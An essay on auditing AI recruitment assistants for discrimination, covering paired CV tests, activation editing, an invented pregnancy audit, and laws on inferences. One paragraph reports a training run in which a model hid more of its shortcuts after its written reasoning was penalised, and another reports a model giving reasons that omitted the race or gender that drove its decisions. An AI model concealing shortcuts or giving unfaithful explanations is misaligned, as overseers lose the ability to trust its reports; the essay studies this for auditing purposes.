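To show that a model acts on a trait, an inspector has to change something and check whether the model's decision changes too. Being able to recover the trait does not show that it affects the decision, as *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes about ethnic background in de-identified CVs. The inspector can edit the input, such as one line of a CV, or edit the model's activations while it reads the CV. Anyone who can use the model can test an edited CV. Editing activations requires control over the computer that runs the model, but it can connect the decision more closely to the trait.

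### Changing one detail of a CV

Economists have long tested human employers with invented CVs. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent such CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The method is more exact with a model, because an inspector can submit the same CV twice under different names, which a human recruiter would notice.

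In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.

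A paired test that is too simple can miss a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs with different names and pronouns. The models were told not to discriminate, and with little other information they treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. An inspector should therefore test a recruitment assistant with the employer's own instructions.

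Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed these gaps. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was her 20 years of experience. One stated reason for rejecting "Todd Baker", whose CV was otherwise identical, was that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

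Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is only an analogy, but rules that punish stated inferences could likewise reduce statements about pregnancy without reducing the number of pregnant applicants a system rejects.

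A difference in results between paired CVs proves that the decision depends on the detail that changed, but that detail may signal more than one trait. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, confirmed that names that suggest race also suggest social class, so a test based on names measures the response to both. An inspector can reduce this problem by using several cues that have little in common except the trait. For pregnancy, one set of CVs might mention an antenatal class and another a planned maternity leave. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes software that generates test CVs, changing one demographic characteristic at a time while keeping the qualifications fixed.

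### Removing a trait from the activations

To edit a trait, researchers first look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. They run two groups of texts through the model, one that signals the trait and one that does not, then average each group's activations in a layer and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the direction, a list with one number for each activation in the layer. A text's position along it indicates which group the text's activations resemble more, and how strongly.

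Karvonen and Marks then moved every text to the midpoint between the groups. For one trait, the edit is:

h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the edited list and u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product h · u is the text's position along the direction, and m is the midpoint. If texts about pregnant applicants had an average position of 4 and other texts an average of 2, the edit would move every text to position 3 and leave the part of each list at right angles to the direction unchanged.

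The researchers used short artificial scenarios to find directions for race and gender. They then applied the edit at every layer and token while four open models processed real CVs. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1.

Their most persuasive experiment used CVs that had no names but listed membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. An edit based on names largely removed this gap too, although names and colleges are quite different cues. A college can also signal prestige or region, but a direction learned from names is less likely to remove an effect of prestige.

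The edit had side effects. Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, and the share of applicants it accepted in the realistic setting rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in acceptance mainly to correcting the bias, but a rise this large suggests that the edit may also have affected judgements unrelated to race or gender.

An inspector can remove the direction from the model's activations to test whether its unequal treatment depends on that direction. The inspector can also add the direction to the activations for CVs that contain no cue. If the model then rejects applicants it would otherwise have accepted, the direction is sufficient to cause rejections.

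### An illustrative audit

In an invented example, an inspector suspects that a recruitment assistant rejects pregnant applicants. The inspector takes 1,000 CVs with female names and makes two versions of each. Version A mentions a yoga class and version B mentions an antenatal yoga class. The inspector uses female names because the antenatal class would otherwise also reveal the applicant's gender.

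The assistant assesses each version separately. It shortlists both versions of 210 CVs, neither version of 660, only version A of 90 and only version B of 40. It therefore shortlists 300 of the 1,000 CVs in version A and 250 in version B, a gap of 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks also used, checks whether chance could plausibly explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs in which both versions received the same decision:

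χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (90 − 40)² ÷ 130 = 19.2

Here b is the number of pairs in which the assistant shortlisted only version A, and c the number in which it shortlisted only version B. If the antenatal class made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of audits. A value of 19.2 is strong evidence that the class affects the decision. (Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which would give 18.5.)

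The inspector then finds a direction for pregnancy using texts that have nothing to do with yoga or recruitment, and repeats the audit with that direction removed. As a control, the inspector also repeats it with a random direction removed:

| Activations | Only A shortlisted | Only B shortlisted | Gap in points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 40 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Pregnancy direction removed | 66 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
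| Random direction removed | 88 | 41 | 4.7 | 17.1 |

These results would support the conclusions that the assistant penalises signs of pregnancy and that the penalty depends on information along this direction. The paired CVs alone could not support the second conclusion.

The figure of 0.29 does not prove that the edit removed the whole gap. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −1.6 to 2.8 points, so a smaller penalty could remain. The inspector also needs to know whether the gap itself changed, and comparing a significant result with an insignificant one is not enough to show that. The gap fell by 4.4 points, and if the two runs are treated as independent, the interval for that fall is about 1.3 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero.

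After the edit, the assistant still made different decisions about the two versions of 126 CVs. It may be inconsistent even when CVs are identical, which the inspector can check by submitting version A twice. If it nearly always makes the same decision both times, mentioning an antenatal class still changes individual outcomes, but about as often in one direction as in the other. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar effect when it changed applicants' names, and argues that such arbitrary treatment is harmful even though tests that compare group averages miss it.

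Audits that compare more than two groups need a further correction. Morla and colleagues compared six groups and measured chance variation by running the same test twice. The difference between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times as large as the difference between two scores, even if all the variation is random. In an earlier draft, the researchers omitted this correction and reported a substantial disparity that did not exist.

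### Why remove a random direction?

Editing a model can close the gap between racial groups by damaging the model. Nguyen and Tan removed information about race from Gemma 2B, a small open model that had been making biased hiring decisions (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, 2025). The gap fell to zero because the model rejected everyone. It also rejected everyone when they instead removed the same amount of information at random. An inspector who looked only at the gap would have concluded that race had caused the bias and that the edit had fixed it.

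In university admissions, by contrast, removing the race information reduced Nguyen and Tan's measure of bias by about 80%, and the model still admitted more than 60% of applicants from each group. Removing random information again led it to reject everyone, so the improvement depended on which information the researchers removed. In the illustrative audit, the inspector would also have to check that the assistant still shortlists about as many applicants as before and still prefers qualified ones.

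A random direction can also be too weak a control. Nguyen and Tan removed 500 dimensions at once, but a single random direction in a layer with 4,096 activations usually contains very little of what the model represents. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 472 combinations of a concept and a model. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the model's separation of the concept by 66% on average, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A more demanding control would be the direction for another detail that varies as much between CVs, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence.

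The inspector should also confirm that the control changed the model's answers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the control was to remove a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but hardly affected how often the model showed the behaviour under study. Removing the direction fitted to that behaviour reduced the number of answers showing it from 21 to 9 in the first test and from 23 to 5 in the second.

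*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes that such edits should be complete, removing the whole representation of the trait, and selective, leaving everything else unchanged. If the edit is incomplete, the gap may remain and the inspector may wrongly conclude that pregnancy was not the reason. If it is unselective, the gap may close because the edit also removed something else, such as an expectation that the applicant will want to work part-time. The study found that replacing one value of a property with another was more reliable than erasing the property.

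### Traits that a model represents but hardly uses

A model can represent people's traits in detail without making much use of them. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B, a small open model, represented 169 groups of Americans, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani compared the difference in their answers to real opinion surveys with the difference in how the model's activations represented them. In some parts of the model, the two measures matched fairly well. For groups defined by age and political party, the correlation was about 0.6, even after Robbani corrected for having picked the location with the best match.

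Robbani then asked the model to predict each group's survey answers. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. The model contained a reasonably accurate representation of how the groups differed but hardly used it to make these predictions.

Robbani looked for hidden effects by copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, one layer at a time. Only the effect for the combination of race and political ideology remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.002), and that combination was among those the model represented least faithfully. This is good evidence that an inspector cannot judge how much a model uses a trait by how well a probe can detect it.

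The study concerned survey answers, and Robbani ran the copying experiments on only one model. Changing a single layer could also have missed information that other layers duplicate. The large hiring gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments suggest that a recruitment assistant might use the same traits much more.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined a task in which information about race strongly affected the output. They gave three small open models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race, for example by mentioning an interpreter, and asked the models to name the patient's race. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

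The researchers identified neurons associated with explicit racial terms and others associated with proxies, such as countries and languages. They then reversed each group's effect on cases the models had got wrong. Changing the neurons for explicit terms eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. Changing the proxy neurons left part of the bias, possibly because other parts of the network carried the same information. In Llama, the proxy neurons had been more active but changing them had less effect, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

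These results may not transfer well to hiring. Hu and colleagues asked the models to name a race, so suppressing neurons associated with the word "Asian" may simply have made the models less likely to give that answer, and a decision to reject an applicant doesn't contain the word. Stronger edits also damaged the models. At the highest setting, Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

### Proxies and updates

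*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs written for Singapore. The languages an applicant spoke helped models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. CVs associated with Chinese and white men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. If an assistant gives fewer points for certain hobbies without inferring gender, removing the gender direction may change nothing. A paired test would still reveal the effect, but only if the inspector varied the hobby.

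An inspector's choice of which traits to test matters as much as the choice of cues. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the disadvantage to disabled applicants.

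Test results can also become outdated when a provider changes the model. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and human preferences. That training increased the advantage for women about fivefold and made the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and was no longer significant in GPT-5.4 mini.

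After a model is updated, an inspector can easily repeat the paired test with the same CVs. The inspector has to find the direction for a trait again, however, because the new activations may represent it differently. Nguyen and Tan's edit sometimes failed even within the same model. When they located information about race using applications written as ordinary text, the resulting edit did not properly correct the bias in applications that presented the same kind of information as a bulleted list.

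### Testing an agent with memory

An agent's bias may be in its notes rather than in how it represents an applicant. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes hiring assistants that infer a recruiter's decision procedure from past actions and store it in plain language. Suppose a recruiter has often rejected parents returning from leave, and the agent notes that the recruiter prefers people without recent career breaks. The agent could then reject such parents without inferring anything about their families. Editing a parenthood direction might have no effect, but the inspector could delete the note and see whether the agent's decisions changed.

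*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) proposes that a second model check notes for bias when an agent retrieves them and attach a warning if it finds any. This could help an inspector find suspicious notes, but the checker might miss a rule that looks neutral, such as one about career breaks.

Memory also makes it harder to run a fair paired test. If the agent stores a note about version A of a CV, the note may influence its assessment of version B. The inspector would have to restore the same memory before each run. The inspector would also have to give the agent the same saved web pages, because live search results might change between runs.

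An agent may treat applicants unequally before the final decision, for example by searching longer for problems in one person's past. Morla and colleagues record whether a model asks for more information about some groups than others, but they did not let it run tools, so their test does not cover what an agent finds or how it uses the result. To check this, an inspector needs a log of the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the notes it retrieved. The AI Act will require high-risk recruitment systems to record events automatically, but it does not expressly require a copy of an agent's memory at the time of each decision.

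### Who could run these tests?

A paired test needs no access to a model's parameters, so an employer, an auditor or an outside researcher can run one on any product they can use. Morla and colleagues say their benchmark costs less than $10 per model. They also cite a method that can reach the same accuracy as ordinary sampling with up to 40 times fewer queries. Because the applicants are invented, the inspector does not have to collect sensitive data about real people.

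Anyone with a suitable computer can edit a model's activations if the developer has published its weights. For other models, an inspector needs the provider's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could edit activations only in the four open models. Testing an open model instead of the one an employer uses would provide weak evidence, because the gaps vary so much between models.

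Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, evaluate general-purpose models. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but the quoted wording is probably broad enough to cover an experiment on them. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

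The AI Office may evaluate a model only to check the provider's compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models do not include treating job applicants equally, so the AI Office would probably have to argue that discrimination by a widely used model was a systemic risk. It has a more direct route if the same company provides both the model and the recruitment system, because it can supervise the system as well.

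National market-surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on high-risk systems, can demand documents and datasets from providers, and source code if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. If an authority cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request a technical test if the documents are not enough. For recruitment systems, the requirements these authorities would enforce apply only from December 2027.

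Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data-protection authorities obtain the personal data and information they need and access a company's data-processing equipment. In a 2024 audit report on AI in recruitment, cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), Britain's Information Commissioner's Office found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, sometimes from their names. The tools included these inferences in their output, so auditors could find them without editing activations.

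In the United States, a court might order disclosure to the people bringing a case. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claimants' experts could seek permission to test the software, though Workday would probably object that its models are trade secrets.

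A provider could protect its weights by running the edits on its own computers under an inspector's supervision. The inspector would supply the CVs and the directions to remove, and would receive only the decisions. To make manipulation harder, the inspector could supply random and unrelated directions along with the pregnancy direction, without telling the provider which was which.

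## Should the law target the inference, its quality or its effects?

Even if an inspector proves that a recruitment assistant acts on signs of pregnancy, lawmakers have to decide what is wrong with that. They could forbid the inference, require the firm to show that the inference is well founded, or intervene only when someone uses it to cause harm. Privacy scholars have argued for versions of all three. The choice is more complicated because some laws require companies to infer things about people, such as whether a user is a child.

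### A duty to justify inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European law gives people some control over the data a company collects about them but very little over how the company evaluates them. Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, including those that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and hard-to-verify predictions or opinions used for important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right would apply even if a human made the decision.

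Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Target could still have built its pregnancy score and tested it on a small sample. Before scoring every regular female customer, it would have had to explain why shopping records are acceptable evidence of pregnancy, why choosing coupons required knowing who was pregnant, and how often the score was wrong.

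The person concerned could then challenge the result. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns her home, she can show that she does not, and the company would presumably correct its records. But if it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nobody can yet prove it wrong. Jade could argue that the data was irrelevant or incomplete, but the company could keep its prediction, because Wachter and Mittelstadt deliberately leave the final judgement to the company.

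A 2010 German provision, no longer in force, required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from predicting someone's behaviour from their address alone.

One objection is that an accurate inference can still wrong someone. The agent that uncovered a volunteer's secret affair in Paleka and colleagues' study was right. The proposal partly answers this, because reliability is only one of the three points a company must justify. But a company can't measure whether an inference is acceptable the way it can measure an error rate. A retailer might say that useful coupons justify the pregnancy score, while a customer might say that her pregnancy is none of the retailer's business. As models improve, more inferences will pass the reliability test, so people's protection will depend increasingly on the other two points, which are vaguer.

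Inaccurate inferences can also be dangerous in ways a reliability test might not capture. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (Cofone, 2026) gives the example of an abuser looking for a victim who gets five possible addresses from a data broker. Four are wrong, but the abuser now has only five places to check.

The proposal also assumes that a company knows in advance what it will infer. Target did, but the building firm's agent decides what to find out as it works, so the firm could justify only a list of permitted inferences in advance, which is hard to enforce.

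### Solove's case against lists of sensitive data

Many privacy laws give extra protection to a list of sensitive traits. In *Data Is What Data Does*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) argues that this approach cannot work, because the lists are arbitrary and ordinary data can easily stand in for the data on them. A company can get around a law that protects only data stating a trait by inferring the trait from something else. But if the law also protects data that merely reveals a trait, as the Court of Justice has held, nearly all personal data may be sensitive, and most organisations are already breaking the law.

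*The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) cites an overview of 327 studies of what can be inferred about people. In one well-known example, researchers used Facebook "likes" to tell which of two users was a Democrat and which a Republican 85% of the time, and which was Black and which white 95% of the time. Solove adds that such inferences make consent meaningless. Target's customers, for example, thought they were revealing only that they bought soap and lotion.

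Colorado's rule on sensitive data inferences partly avoids this dilemma, because it applies to ordinary records only once a company infers a sensitive trait from them. Consent remains a problem, because the company may not know when it collects the data what it will later be able to infer.

*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) describes another weakness of individual control. In an "inference economy", companies use data about many people to make predictions about others. Target found a pattern in data about women in its baby-shower registry, then applied it to customers who had never joined the registry. If one of those customers had deleted her own records, the pattern would have remained. Solow-Niederman therefore wants the law to look at relations between the organisations that collect data, those that process it and the people affected. For example,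 a law could limit which data a shop may pass to a company that builds predictive models.

Ohm (2021), reviewing an earlier draft of her paper in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, notes that she accepts that inference can serve science as well as cause harm, and that she leaves some of the hard questions about separating the two to later work. In 2023, British researchers using loyalty card data reported that women with ovarian cancer had bought more painkillers and indigestion remedies in the months before their diagnosis. This inference is much like Target's, but it might help doctors find cancer earlier.

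### Regulating harm and risk instead

Solove would instead make legal protection proportionate to the harm and risk of what an organisation does with data. A pregnancy score might then need few safeguards when a shop uses it to choose coupons, but strict ones when an employer uses it to choose staff. Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, quotes a paper by Solove that compares this with how governments hold food and drug companies accountable. It recommends limits on data collection, duties of loyalty to users, and liability for reckless design and harmful algorithms. Aggarwal (2024) also favours targeting harmful uses, because restricting the inferences themselves could mean losing their future benefits.

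The main difficulty is that harm is often hard to prove. Solove himself points out in *Privacy and Data Security Harms* that American courts usually find no harm when a company improperly shares someone's data. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared people's names with a government list that included suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and had marked thousands of people as possible matches. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people to claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It rejected the claims of another 6,332 whose files contained the same kind of misleading alert, because the agency had not sent their reports to anyone.

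In *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (2024), Zeide discusses what Cofone calls the "privacy fallacy", in which the legal system accepts in theory that privacy is valuable in itself but in practice treats it mainly as a means to other things. According to *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), however, courts in biometric cases have recognised that creating a faceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a face, is significant even if nobody uses it further.

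Harm can also be impossible to remedy by the time the law responds, or never be discovered. If software rejects an applicant because she is pregnant, she will probably never learn why. A law based on risk could require safeguards before anyone is hurt, which is why an approach like drug regulation, the comparison Solove draws, is more promising than liability alone. But a regulator would then have to estimate the risk of each use in advance, which is hard for a model with thousands of uses.

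### Can an inference violate privacy at all?

Some philosophers doubt that drawing a conclusion about someone can violate their privacy. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends an "Inference Principle", under which anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The free-speech objection to American privacy rules is similar.

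In one of Mainz's examples, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics private and had no idea that his truck revealed them. Mainz thinks Tim has not violated Jones's privacy, because Tim learned both facts legitimately and only combined them. Mainz also relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that spying on someone can violate their privacy but knowing something about them cannot.

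Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that people give up their privacy only over what they intend to reveal. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher discovers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. On their view, he violated her privacy, and even Sherlock Holmes would infringe it by deducing her disorder from stories she told at a party. Mainz replies that this asks too much of people. On his reading, if Tim already knew how truck owners vote and could not help inferring how Jones votes, Tim would have to cover his ears whenever Jones mentioned his truck.

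Mainz's reply is persuasive about neighbours, and Annabel's case seems so bad partly because the researcher published what he had deduced. The reply is less persuasive about companies, because a company that scores its customers creates records that it can sell, hackers can steal and others can act on. A legislature can regulate those records without claiming that mere knowledge violates anyone's rights.

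The principle also has two limits. First, it protects only inferences from legitimately obtained information, and Mainz is willing to concede that companies obtained much of their data illegitimately. Under the GDPR, a company normally has to collect data for a specified purpose, so a shop that recorded purchases to handle returns might not be entitled to use them to predict pregnancies. Second, the principle concerns only privacy, so it would not entitle an employer to reject Annabel because of her disorder.

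### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International wants governments to stop drawing one kind of inference altogether. Its *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) called for a ban on risk profiling, meaning any assessment of how likely people are to break a law or rule, in law enforcement, social security and migration. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even if a human made the final decision. Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) says authorities should also stop the development, production and sale of such systems.

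This goes much further than the AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. One of Amnesty's examples is an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of social benefits. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated differences from the income they had reported as evidence of overpayment. Such simple arithmetic would probably not count as AI under the European definition.

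Amnesty argues that better software would not solve the problem, because authorities lack reliable records of what they want to predict. They use rearrests to represent reoffending, for example, or honest mistakes in benefit claims to represent fraud. Acting on a prediction can also produce data that seem to confirm it. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of each group make an error in their claim. An agency checks 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and finds 100 errors in the first and 25 in the second. If it trains its next model on those totals without allowing for the number of checks, the first group will look four times as risky.

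Human review comes too late to prevent all of the harm, because the system has already singled people out for investigation. Amnesty International also objects to accurate profiles, since they make people suspects for resembling others.

Amnesty surveyed 133 academic publications and looked for research more favourable to prediction. Its evidence that many existing systems are unreliable is fairly strong. A survey of past work is weaker support for its claim that sufficiently good data "does not and will never exist". The objection to judging people by their resemblance to others does not depend on that claim, but it would apply equally to insurers and lenders, for which Amnesty recommends safeguards rather than a ban.

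The ban would still allow investigations based on someone's own conduct, such as when payroll records show that a claimant has an undeclared job. Agencies could also choose some cases at random. If a profile has any predictive value, random checks would find fewer errors for the same effort, and a government would have to decide whether to accept that in exchange for fairer treatment.

### Which inferences do users accept?

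Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States about inferences from their own conversations. The participants uploaded their histories to a tool that listed possible inferences about them, such as that someone might be socially isolated. They then rated 215 of these inferences. They had chosen about half of them themselves, and the tool had selected the rest as especially sensitive.

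Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Of the inferences that caused discomfort, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate, so a rule that dealt only with errors would have missed the 15 accurate ones. Participants were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

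Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Recipient and use | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

These results favour rules on use, but the study paired each recipient with a single use, so it cannot show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who strongly object to profiling might not have uploaded their conversations. The tool's inferences may also differ from any that ChatGPT makes itself.

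Users' preferences cannot settle the legal question. As Wachter and Mittelstadt point out, a practice isn't justified just because people have come to expect it. The study also didn't cover the views of the relatives, colleagues and friends whom users mention in their chats.

### When the law wants an inference

A general ban on inferring personal traits would conflict with laws that protect children. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms must offer an alternative to official identity documents for proving age, so many rely partly on estimates from a user's face or behaviour. They have to assess adults too in order to find the children. The law restricts the use of personal information collected for this purpose and requires the platform to destroy it afterwards. It is less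 clear how these limits apply to an estimate drawn from posts the platform already held for other reasons.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with the conflict differently. Online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, but they do not have to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. The Act therefore does not require platforms to profile everyone, but it leaves some children unprotected.

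A strict ban on reusing age estimates could also do harm. In January 2026 OpenAI began using account activity to estimate whether ChatGPT users are under 18, to give minors stricter safety settings. It also uses the estimate to keep adverts away from them. A sensible rule would allow that second use but forbid the sale of lists of teenagers.

Other laws require chatbots to respond to signs of crisis. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without including users' personal information.

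A system that looks for such signs will produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 15 in every 10,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector recognised 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 113 people in every 10,000, of whom only 13 or 14 showed such signs. The required quality of an inference depends on how it is used. This error rate is acceptable if the chatbot merely offers a helpline number, but not if the provider calls the police or tells an insurer.

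California's SB 243 keeps users' names out of reports to the state, but it does not specifically limit how long an operator may keep its own record of whom it flagged. In Europe such a record would be health data. The GDPR allows health data to be used without consent to protect someone's life only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which most chatbot users are not. A provider would therefore probably need explicit consent in advance or a national law that permits the processing.

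Testing for discrimination can require the most sensitive inferences, because a company cannot compare how its software treats ethnic groups without some information about who belongs to them. Tests with invented CVs avoid this problem, but they do not show how the software treated real applicants. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must limit reuse of the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

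American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages. Regulators have therefore sometimes estimated it from surnames and addresses:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the estimated probability of being Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%. That estimate would be a poor basis for deciding anything about that person, but such estimates can help reveal racial differences across thousands of loans. In 2013 American regulators used this method in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million.

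New York City takes a stricter approach to hiring tools. Under its guidance on Local Law 144, auditors may not use inferred race or sex. They must use information that applicants have given, or test data if there is too little of it. This prevents wrong guesses but leaves applicants who decline to answer out of the comparison.

Deletion can also make later inspections harder. Once a provider has deleted the data it used to test for bias, an inspector cannot repeat the test and has to trust the provider's records or collect sensitive data again.
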